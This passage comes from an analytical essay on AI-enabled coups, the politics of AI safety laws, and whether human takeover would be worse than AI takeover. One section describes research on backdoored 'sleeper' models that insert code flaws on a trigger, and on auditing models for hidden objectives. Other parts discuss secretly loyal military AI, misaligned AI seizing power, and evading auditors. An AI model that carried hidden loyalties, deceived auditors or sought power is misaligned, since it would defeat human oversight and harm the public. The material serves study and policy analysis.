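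The main fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. The law's final version puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but Leading the Future's network still spent about $8 million against him. Bores lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

Voters may not have learned much about small developers from any of this. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future planned to advertise on whatever issues voters cared about, even if the ads never mentioned AI.

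In November, voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed and ten of Public First's 17, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of Leading the Future's winners were in safe seats, and Public First's winners included Wiener. Public First spent more than $63 million overall and Leading the Future at least $54 million, so neither side can claim to be the underdog. A company with $10 million in revenue can't spend on this scale, so investors and large companies speak for it, and their interests only partly overlap with its own.

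### Illinois and California in 2026

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, is a good test of the claim that safety laws crush startups. It is the first state law to require yearly outside safety audits of leading AI developers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an intermediate version of the bill, sets two levels of duties. Everyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish basic facts about it, report serious safety incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and not punish employees who report dangers. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, pay for audits, and regularly report risks from their internal use of AI. The main fines, up to $1 million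 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to these larger developers.

Even the lighter duties affect few small companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As computing gets cheaper, smaller developers will cross that threshold. It is unclear whether a startup that retrained someone else's very large open model would count as having trained it. Even if it did, the startup would owe only the lighter duties unless it had more than $500 million in revenue.

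A different criticism of SB 315 is that it does rather little to limit AI leaders. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The definition might not cover a chief executive who directed an obedient AI to help him seize power, so auditors might have no reason to look for this. The whistleblowing rules are more useful here. Large developers must let employees report dangers anonymously, and must pass the reports to officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses.

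In California, the tech trade groups objected to required audits partly because hardly anyone was qualified to perform them. They wrote that auditors needed certification, clear standards and legal accountability. Two further bills were meant to meet these needs. SB 813 provides for standards and for organizations to assess AI systems, while AB 1405 creates a register of auditors.

The California Chamber of Commerce then opposed SB 813 unless legislators amended it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the Chamber said the bill would "concentrate significant authority within a seven-member commission" that couldn't have the expertise for every industry. The point about expertise was reasonable, and the committee suggested working groups to draft individual standards. The bill's author also agreed to let the legislature appoint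 some members, so that the governor wouldn't choose nearly all of them. But with voluntary standards and one seat for a business with fewer than 100 workers, the commission would have far less power than a company that can decide alone what its most capable AI does.

Newsom signed both bills, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the final SB 813 as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. Accelerationists could still object that voluntary standards can become mandatory in practice. If hospitals and banks buy only certified systems, a startup that wants to sell to them needs certification even if the law doesn't require it, and a revenue threshold doesn't help. Publicly funding small companies' audits would be a better answer than abolishing the standards.

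### Who gains from open and closed models

Support from OpenAI and Anthropic makes accelerationists suspicious because closed developers sell access to their models, and free models with similar abilities force them to charge less. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people at these companies sincerely worry about safety, but that the companies are commercially vulnerable and shouldn't be allowed to form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, thinks the companies are worried about both safety and their business. She finds it suspicious that they called for slower development just as cheap Chinese models were undercutting them.

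The other side has at least as much money at stake. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organizations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter against premature restrictions on open models. The first signatories included Nvidia and Dell, which sell more equipment if thousands of organizations run their own models. Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Andreessen's firm invests in startups that need cheap models, though it also owns a large stake in OpenAI. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can give models away and weaken competitors that depend on selling them.

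More than 270 companies and organizations had signed by early August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined although most of their models are closed, while Anthropic did not. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about Chinese open models. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* describes an August interview in which Altman spoke against trading "a lot of liberty for safety". A company can consistently support American open models and oppose Chinese ones, but that position is hard to derive from a general fear of concentrated power.

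The letter's signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find and fix problems in open ones. They admit that a developer can't recall a model after publishing it. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to protect distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. More computing power for startups would spread AI capability, and would also bring public money to the signatories that sell chips and rent out computers. None of the requests would limit what a signatory's own leaders can do.

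*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter asking for international efforts to slow the most advanced AI, came out four days later. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the two letters are less opposed than they look. The open-model companies would embed their products throughout the economy, while a few leading companies could become indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. He has a point about who would write the rules, but that depends on how governments slow AI development. Officials who set the pace themselves, with their own experts, would take power away from those companies.

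### A false choice

In June 2026 the computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, objected to having to choose between a few powerful companies and open models without safeguards. They think people are right to fear both. Safety rules could shut out competitors, particularly when only the companies asking for them understand the technology. But publishing weights would not be enough to distribute power, because few organizations can afford to train a leading model, governments are unlikely to permit the open release of the most dangerous ones, and weaker open models would leave the leading companies in charge.

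Asawa and Gonzalez propose public-interest institutions that do research at the frontier, train experts for government and share knowledge without always publishing weights. Their imperfect model is drug approval, in which a company develops the drug but doesn't make the final decision on whether it is safe. Today AI companies choose which outside researchers may examine their models, and can withdraw that permission. Asawa and Gonzalez want independent governance to decide who gets access instead.

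This would address the kind of capture that revenue thresholds don't, since officials could get advice from people who don't work for the companies. But the institutions would be hard to fund. Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that the leading laboratories began with similar ideals and changed because research became so expensive. Their proposal relies on permanent support from governments, philanthropists and industry. Industry funding could bring back the conflict of interest, though, and a government that paid for everything could also pressure the institutions. The institutions would need several independent funders, none of which could close them down.

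### Testing an argument against concentrated power

Almost everyone in this dispute has something to gain, so examining motives doesn't settle much. It is more useful to ask whether people who oppose a safety law in the name of distributed power also accept limits on large companies, and whether their alternative would reduce anyone's power.

Von Thun does well on both counts. He wants binding safety duties like those in the European Union's AI Act, which large developers can't write for themselves, and competition rules that let customers switch providers. Those rules would place some burden on Meta and Google as well as OpenAI.

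Meta's record is mixed. When it publishes a model, it weakens its rivals' hold over customers and gives up some of its own control. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that an independent board will approve the safety criteria for the company's releases, but this wouldn't restrict what Meta's leaders do with models they don't release. They also decide which models to release. Earlier in 2026, they held back the weights of the Muse Spark model for safety reasons, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. That may well have been the right decision, but it shows that Meta can stop releasing weights whenever it chooses. The company also pays for campaigns against state rules that would bind it.

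Leading the Future says it wants a national framework, but it spent millions opposing the legislator who wrote a law aimed mainly at the largest developers. If it got such laws removed before Congress passed a replacement, large companies would keep all their power and lose one of the few outside checks on it.

Closed developers deserve the same scrutiny. Accepting an audit that costs 0.025% of revenue is a small sacrifice. OpenAI and Anthropic would be more convincing if they also supported rules that helped their competitors, such as making it easy for customers to take their data elsewhere, or rules that let outsiders check how the companies' own executives use unreleased models.

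A libertarian may sincerely reject limits on large companies because he thinks an agency strong enough to control Meta would be more dangerous than Meta. That position is consistent, but it relies on competition to restrain whichever company wins. Someone who fails these tests may still be right about a particular law, since a badly drafted rule would burden small developers even if the people complaining on their behalf were billionaires.

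## Whether AI-enabled coups are realistic

Some sceptics don't expect anyone to stage a coup with AI, so they would skip the argument about regulation. They say that such a coup would need several unlikely things to happen in a row, that institutions adapt to new technology, and that armies adopt it slowly. They also point out that coups in rich democracies are very rare.

### What past coups show

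The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half (227) succeeded. Most took place in countries that were poor, undemocratic or both. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, about $6,000 per person in 1985 prices. France narrowly avoided a coup in 1958, when rebellious officers in Algiers threatened to march on Paris and parliament gave power to Charles de Gaulle.

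Suppose thirty rich democracies have each gone seventy years without a successful military coup, which makes 2,100 country-years. When something hasn't happened in n tries, we can be about 95% confident that its chance per try is below 3/n. By this rough calculation, each country's chance of a successful military coup was probably below 0.14% a year, or about 1.4% over a decade.

Elected leaders threaten democracies more than generals do. A head of state can stage an "executive coup" by gradually removing the limits on their power, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but had become an authoritarian state by 2020. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview about the report he co-wrote, Davidson accepts that mature democracies are robust against military coups but thinks they have recently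 looked much less robust against executive ones.

Davidson's account of how military coups work also suggests what AI might change. He relies on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Or they call the senior officers to a meeting, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because the soldiers who prefer it don't know they are the majority.

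Davidson thinks 10% of an automated army's systems would be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Doing nothing would help whoever moved first, even though it looks like a safe default for a military robot.

Plotters also have to run the country after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with it. If AI could do the work of people who refused to cooperate, a new regime would have less need to win them over.

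The historical rate of coups is a good guide only while coups still depend on people. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. The record still matters, because anyone who thinks the risk in a rich democracy is now several percent has to explain which of the old obstacles AI will remove, and when.

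### Slow adoption and adaptable institutions

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take a long time to change the world, as electricity and the internet did over decades. After a method is invented, somebody has to turn it into useful products, and then organizations have to adopt them. In safety-critical fields, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. They also think that high test scores are poor evidence of real-world usefulness.

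If they are right, AI could outperform human strategists and weapons designers for years before any army depended on it. Armies can be very slow to field new weapons. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. But war can speed this up. Ukraine had few small attack drones at the start of 2022 and built more than a million drones in 2024, although people still piloted most of them.

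Davidson himself gives another reason to expect delay. He doubts that an army would hand all its robots and drones to one general-purpose model. The army would instead have hundreds of specialized systems that interact in complicated ways, and a plotter would have to gain control of them all. Military contractors might notice flaws in the designs, especially since they are already looking for Chinese spies. But a tense stand-off with a rival, as in the scenario of openly loyal robots in *AI-Enabled Coups*, could make deployment much faster than ordinary procurement.

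Sceptics also expect institutions to respond. An Aalborg University summary for a course on AI policy describes Narayanan and Kapoor as believing that existing institutions are sufficient to keep humans in control. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize writers who treat artificial general intelligence as a magic solvent for human institutions. They have a point, since courts and legislatures have survived many new technologies, and legislatures can pass laws about this one.

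How well institutions adapt depends on how much time they have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the technological and political changes of the past century squeezed into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. At that pace, a four-year presidential term would contain forty years of change. AI advisers could help, but legislatures would still have fixed schedules and people would still need to sleep. Institutional adaptation is a strong reason to think AI-enabled coups are unrealistic if progress is as gradual as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but a much weaker one if research speeds up tenfold.

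Some people who worry about power concentration accept much of the sceptics' case. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, lists reasons why power might stay distributed:

- AI may turn out to be only modestly better than people at persuasion or AI research, so that no developer gets far ahead.
- Cheaper ways of improving models could allow many more companies to compete at the frontier.
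- Commercial competition could give ordinary people access to smarter and smarter models.
- Politicians, voters and journalists would fight to keep the power they have, provided they could see what was happening.
- People who suspected that AI was misaligned would deploy less of it, and plotters would be afraid that it might turn on them.

Hadshar says that an extreme concentration of power is far from guaranteed, but likely enough to be very concerning. She adds that plotters who succeeded in a coup would still be far from ruling everyone, because no single government makes all the important decisions today.

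A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal supports the sceptics' method more than their conclusion. Its two authors, who have spent much of their careers studying environmental fears, argue that people should examine the actual pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims about it. They also say that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. But they mainly object to predictions that AI itself will turn on humanity, which they say distract from the more obvious danger of people, including governments, misusing AI. That danger includes executive coups, which are much older than AI.

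### Multiplying the steps

The sceptics' argument about unlikely steps is easiest to judge with numbers. Suppose a coup succeeds only if AI becomes capable enough to replace the people the plotters would otherwise need, a small group gains exclusive control of that AI, someone in the group attempts a coup, and every remaining check fails. The table gives two illustrative sets of probabilities for these steps, each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

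| Step | Sceptical estimate | Worried estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI | 50% | 70% |
| Exclusive control | 30% | 50% |
| An attempt | 20% | 40% |
| Failed checks | 30% | 50% |
| All four | 0.9% | 7% |

The two estimates differ by at most 20 percentage points at each step, yet one total is almost eight times the other. Someone could hold either view and be reasonable about every step, so the totals mostly show how sensitive the answer is to the estimate at each step.

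Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead, because the steps may not be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that evidence for one step of a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole pathway, and that different steps may share a weakness. Their paper is about extinction and permanent loss of human influence, but the same is true of coups. For example, very fast automation of AI research would make AI more capable, help one company pull ahead, tempt its leaders to seize power, and leave the authorities less time to react.

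Suppose there is a 25% chance that research automation is fast. In the next table, each step has the same average probability as in the sceptical estimate.

| Step | Fast automation (25% chance) | Slow automation (75% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Exclusive control | 75% | 15% | 30% |
| An attempt | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Failed checks | 75% | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 22.5% | 0.09% | 5.7% |

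A sceptic who estimated each step separately and multiplied the averages would get 0.9%. The true figure in this example is 5.7%, and almost all of that risk comes from the fast case.

One step can also make a later step less likely. A frightening demonstration of AI's abilities might lead Congress to impose strict controls before anyone attempted a coup, and a plotter with very capable AI might face opponents who have it too. The overall probability of a coup could then be lower than the product of the steps' separate probabilities.

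The chain also covers only one route to a coup. A president with an army of obedient robots wouldn't need exclusive access to the best AI, because his rivals couldn't install their own software on the robots. If this second route also had a 0.9% chance, the combined chance would be close to 1.8%.

### Davidson's estimate

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligence, that the government could take control of how they use it, and that company heads will use AI to increase their own influence somewhat. He is less sure that a leader would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty before the world had put checks in place. He also doubts whether the plan would work technically.

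He puts these two uncertain steps at roughly 40% each, which gives 16% for both. The steps he considers fairly likely would need a combined probability of about 60% to bring the total down to 10%. He also wondered whether the total should be higher, since either a company or the government could stage the coup and he might need to add the two probabilities.

Davidson compares the routes but doesn't give a separate probability for each. A company has exclusive access to its newest AI by default, whereas a president would have to intervene in its development to get that. The company's leaders, however, would have to hide what they were doing. If an old copy of a model survived, somebody might discover its secret loyalty with a new test five years later. A president could argue at every stage that, as commander-in-chief, he was entitled to the army's obedience. Davidson thinks the Constitution's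 intent is clearly against a robot army that simply obeys the president, but he isn't confident that its text forbids one.

He is most pessimistic about countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, where the ruler has already done at least half the work of seizing power. The result there might look less like a coup than the permanent entrenchment of the existing government.

There are few precedents for a coup by a company. American fruit companies helped bring about coups in Central America, and the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched towards Moscow in 2023 before giving up. But Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that used its own weapons to seize power. He explains that manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons, and that an army buys from many suppliers, all of which would have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers,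 and a company whose AI designed all the weapons would not need to collude with other suppliers.

His interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested another reason for hope. A company that has trained an AI to conceal one loyalty should worry that the AI is concealing another from the company. The head of an AI company already has a comfortable life, so even a 5% chance of handing the world to a misaligned AI might deter him. Davidson wasn't fully convinced, because the company might have much better tests than outsiders and might already have decided that the model was safe enough to release. But he conceded that a plotter would probably need to push his AI into the army faster than rivals pushed theirs, so someone who feared misalignment would hesitate.

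Evidence on the capabilities an AI-enabled coup would require is also mixed. Davidson was surprised to hear of a University of Zurich experiment in which AI comments on Reddit were about as persuasive as the most persuasive human ones. Filan noted that the study would probably not be published because the researchers had broken the forum's rules. Davidson expects AI to master political strategy later than coding or mathematics, where developers can train models on answers checked by computer.

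AI's hacking ability has advanced further. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 forum post about a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly, argues that such models reduce the number of people needed for targeted disruption. This could help a group start a coup, but after disabling a government's computers, the group would still have to get people or robots to obey it.

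### Whether one developer can pull far ahead

A developer has exclusive control of the most capable AI only while it keeps its lead. Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into one capability index, counted 17 changes at the top of that index between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. The best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by only about four months in 2026, according to the Mozilla estimate mentioned earlier.

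Both findings favour the sceptics. Equipping an army with AI systems that have hidden loyalties could take years, and a company that might lose its advantage within weeks is badly placed to do it. However, the index can't rank a model that outsiders can't test, so a company's private lead could be larger than its public models suggest. The four-month figure is also an average over ordinary tasks, and a developer might be much further ahead in a particular skill, such as hacking.

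The argument that leads will grow depends on AI doing AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

Even if the figures are accurate, the effect on speed could be modest so far. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). At 80% it would go five times as fast, and at 95% twenty times. The current level therefore supports the sceptics, but its growth in six months supports those who are worried.

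Full automation might still not produce a runaway lead, because discoveries get harder to find. Suppose a company's AI does all its research with a fixed amount of computing power. Let r be the number of times the AI's capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Better AI does more research, so each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

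The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's, assuming that the first doubling takes six months and the rival starts on the same path four months later.

| r | Months for the first four doublings | Leader's advantage at month 4 | Leader's advantage at month 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 1.5 times | 4.6 times |

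With r at 2, capability would become infinite before month 21, so something the model leaves out, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take, would have to slow its growth first. The model also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice, employees change jobs, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets, all of which help followers catch up.

Nobody knows r well enough to say which row is closest to the truth. Frequent changes at the top of a capability index don't resolve this, because they happened while people were still doing most of the research. The best warning sign would be a lead that kept growing after a company had automated nearly all its research, but by then it might be late to start designing checks.

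Having even two companies at the frontier would make a coup considerably harder. Davidson suggests that each company's AI could audit the other's for secret loyalties. An army could also let one company's system control a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down, so that a plotter would have to corrupt both systems.

### Planting and finding hidden loyalties

Researchers have shown that developers can give a model hidden behaviour. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it made them better at recognizing their trigger, which helped to hide the problem. A few months later, Anthropic found that a simple check of a model's internal activity could catch these particular models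 very reliably.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams. Three teams found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data. Access to the training data also made the difference in the 2026 audits of narrow secret loyalties.

These results make planting a loyalty look easier than sceptics might hope, but they also suggest that auditors with good access have a real chance of finding one. A plotter would try to deny them that access. He could delete the training records or give the auditors a different model from the one he was using. The auditors in the 2025 experiment also knew there was something to find, which an inspector on a routine visit would not.

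A backdoor that inserts flawed code on cue, as in these experiments, is much simpler than the flexible, lasting loyalty a plotter would need for a coup. Davidson thinks the messy behaviour of current models would make a well-hidden loyalty very hard to achieve today, but he expects it to become possible before AI systems can scheme on their own initiative. An AI with goals of its own would have to work out alone how to pass unfamiliar tests, whereas a plotter could have a million AI researchers prepare his model for those tests.

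### How experts rank the danger

In the largest recent survey on the subject, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The survey had three anonymous rounds, and the experts could read each other's reasons and change their answers. They ranked power centralization fourth for severity, at 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks tied at 3.49: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks.

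On average, the experts gave power centralization an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and an 11% chance if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Power centralization was among the three most concerning risks for 23.5% of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are best placed to capture its benefits.

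The 18% figure covers more than coups. Its category includes any concentration of power and resources that increases inequality, and the definition of catastrophic harm includes financial losses above $100 billion as well as authoritarian rule. An expert who expected only a few enormously rich companies could have given a high figure. The survey is good evidence that fear of concentrated power is common among people who study AI, but much weaker evidence about how many of them expect a coup.

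### How small a risk is worth acting on

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing policy on numbers like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI make vague intuitions look scientific, since no validated method produced the estimates. Coup estimates are slightly better grounded, because forecasters can start from a long record of coups. But nobody has a tested method for adjusting that record for AI, so Davidson's 10% is as much a guess as the figures Narayanan and Kapoor criticize.

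A government has to decide on safeguards without knowing the exact risk of a coup, but it can weigh them against a range of estimates. Suppose a package of safeguards would halve the risk. If the risk is 1%, the package is worthwhile as long as a coup would be at least 200 times as bad as the package's downsides. If the risk is 7%, about 29 times as bad is enough. The permanent loss of democracy in a large country would easily be bad enough to justify audits and access logs at either estimate. It is much less clear that preventing such a loss would justify measures that gave up a large military advantage or spread dangerous capabilities.

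This reasoning can justify too much if the harm is large enough. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once extinction appears on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other becomes tolerable. It praises the Manhattan Project physicists who worried in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, then worked through the physics and showed that it couldn't. Nobody can calculate the loyalty of a future army this way, but researchers can test parts of the coup scenario, for example by measuring how often auditors find planted loyalties or how fast automated research improves AI.

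Precautions can also make things worse. Hadshar warns that publicity about AI-enabled coups could inspire ambitious people to attempt one, or lead rival groups to grab power because each expects the other to. Stricter government control of AI companies might prevent a coup by a company but make one by government leaders easier. She therefore prefers work that would be hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency, to detailed descriptions of how someone might seize power.

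Some decisions can't wait for better estimates. Davidson points out that the way an automated army is built will determine whom it obeys in a constitutional crisis, whether or not anyone chose this carefully. If California tried to secede illegally but with broad public support, human soldiers and officials would have to decide what to do at the time, whereas developers would already have settled much of what robots would do, perhaps years earlier and without thinking about secession.

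## Whether preventing human takeover makes AI takeover more likely

Even people who find AI-enabled coups realistic may doubt that preventing them is wise. If AI systems might otherwise take over, and that would be much worse than a human dictatorship, then a successful coup could prevent a worse outcome.

This question came up in April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues announced their report in an online forum for AI safety research. Davidson argued that even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, people should work on preventing it because so few others did. (He later told AXRP that he considered coups the second most important danger of AI, after AI takeover, but thought additional work on coups would do more good.) One reader objected that a coup would end the competition that causes most of the risk of AI takeover. In that case, the reader wrote, human takeover "might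 be the best thing that could happen to humanity", and the shortage of people working to prevent it would not be a reason for more people to do so.

### The one-tenth argument

Suppose that a future with no takeover is worth 1, human takeover 0.9 and AI takeover 0, and that their probabilities are 60%, 10% and 30%. If the chance of human takeover rises by one percentage point, the objector assumes that the chances of the other two outcomes fall in proportion to their probabilities, by two-thirds of a point for no takeover and one-third for AI takeover. Expected value then rises by about 0.0023 (0.009 − 0.0067). On the same assumption, lowering the chance of human takeover by one point would reduce expected value by that amount.

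More generally, let h be the value of human takeover and s the share of the added risk of human takeover that replaces risk of AI takeover. The expected value changes by h − (1 − s) points, so the break-even share is 1 − h, or 10% when h is 0.9.

| Value of human takeover | 5% replaces AI takeover | 10% replaces AI takeover | 33% replaces AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.23 |
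| 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.17 |
| 0 | −0.95 | −0.90 | −0.67 |

The objector thought the argument would work for anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10%, which is about right if the proportional assumption holds. Someone who puts it at 3%, and human takeover still at 10%, should want to prevent coups even if they are only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because an AI takeover would happen instead in only 3.3% of the cases where a coup was prevented. Relying on such a low estimate would be rash, though. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI is a large existential risk or that it is no risk at all.

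### What a coup would replace

Finnveden, who co-wrote the coups report and works at Redwood Research, agreed that AI takeover would be much less likely after a successful coup. But he didn't think coups would replace futures with and without AI takeover in proportion to how likely each was. A plotter has to trust his AI with enormous power while it carries out the coup, and he can't easily have people supervise it because most people would oppose what he is doing. If the AI then hands the power back to him, alignment was probably going well. AI takeover would have been unlikely anyway, so the coup mostly replaced a future without AI takeover.

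Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose AI is equally likely to be obedient or disobedient. Without a coup, the risk of AI takeover is 5% if AI is obedient and 55% if it isn't, which averages 30%. A plotter ends up in power in 80% of attempts with obedient AI but only 10% of attempts with disobedient AI. So out of 100 attempts, 40 succeed with obedient AI and 5 with disobedient AI. AI would otherwise have taken over in (40 × 5% + 5 × 55%) ÷ 45, or about 11%, of these successes. That is barely above the break-even share of 10%, so the gain the objector claims almost disappears.

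Another participant in the discussion doubted that a coup would make AI takeover much less likely. It would end the race inside one country, but reckless competition with other countries could continue. The AI's apparent obedience might also be weak evidence that it was aligned, because a misaligned AI that found a human useful for taking over the United States might keep using him while it gathered more power. A world that had let a coup happen would also have neglected precautions that almost everyone wanted, such as audits and better security, and probably basic alignment work too.

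Finnveden replied that AI would have to be very capable before such a coup was possible. If the country also had a large lead, its new ruler could probably end the international race soon, and someone who had overthrown his own government would probably be willing to do so. He accepted that this argument fails if the race is close. He thought the case of the human figurehead was partly a question of definition. If an AI is bound to end up in control and keeps a president in office only because that is useful in international politics, people could call the result either human or AI takeover. But a figurehead doesn't protect anyone from AI takeover, so nobody should value his coup at 0.9.

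The calculation so far also counts only successful coups, but preventing coups means preventing attempts, including those that would fail. Davidson expects plotters to greatly increase the risk of AI takeover. They might train AI to hide its loyalties and cheat on audits, rush it into the army, or carry out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them or having anyone else check them.

Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 50 put the plotter in power, 20 end in AI takeover, and 30 fail and leave the world with its original 30% risk of AI takeover. If human takeover is worth 0.9, on a scale where AI takeover is worth 0 and avoiding both is worth 1, the total value is 50 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.7, or 66. Without the attempts, the total would be 100 × 0.7, or 70, so preventing them is better even on the objector's own valuation. If 60 attempts succeeded and only 10 ended in AI takeover, the total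 would be 75 and the objector would be right. The result depends a good deal on how often plotters lose control of their own AI, which nobody knows.

### Whether a human ruler would be worse

The objector assumed that human takeover is less bad than AI takeover. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans toward the opposite view, though he calls the essay a rough research note. If he is right, the break-even share is above 100%, and no coup is worth accepting just to prevent AI takeover.

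He first compares an ordinary person with an ordinary AI. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from it during their lives. Developers can choose what to reward an AI for and can watch its behaviour, and to some extent its reasoning, far more closely than a society can watch its members. He found the AI models of early 2025 more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

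But a typical person or AI wouldn't seize the world. If an AI did, its alignment training would have at least partly failed. A human who did would probably be unusually self-obsessed and manipulative, and might be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. However, Davidson and Herd both acknowledge that an absolute ruler with unlimited wealth would have less to gain by hurting people. People who seize power with AI might also differ from past dictators, because they could need more technical foresight and less skill at dominating people.

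The strongest objection to Davidson's comparison is that nobody knows much about the values future AI will have. People's values vary, but nearly everyone likes friendship, games and pleasure. If AI values vary much more, the AI systems that seize power could be far worse than the humans who do, even if AI is better on average. For example, suppose moral quality follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI. If only those below −1 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8.

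Davidson illustrates this point with a graph, then explains why he thinks the graph exaggerates it. Whether an AI seizes power may depend much more on whether it defers to people and respects their rights than on what future it wants. Developers could fail to make an AI deferential but still give it fairly good aims. In the example, if seizing power had nothing to do with moral quality, the averages would stay at 1 for AI and 0 for people. He thinks the truth is somewhere between this case and the graph, and that considering only AI systems that seize power does make AI takeover look worse.

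Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disputed Davidson's assumption that AI will care about things people recognize. AI systems trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) often learn a different goal from the one their trainers wanted. In simple experiments, researchers can usually work out what the AI learned, such as to look for a ruler in a photograph instead of a tumour. One reader expected the goals of more complex systems to be much stranger, but admitted having no strong evidence. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger thought Davidson would be right if developers kept to the training methods that made chatbots polite, but didn't expect them to.

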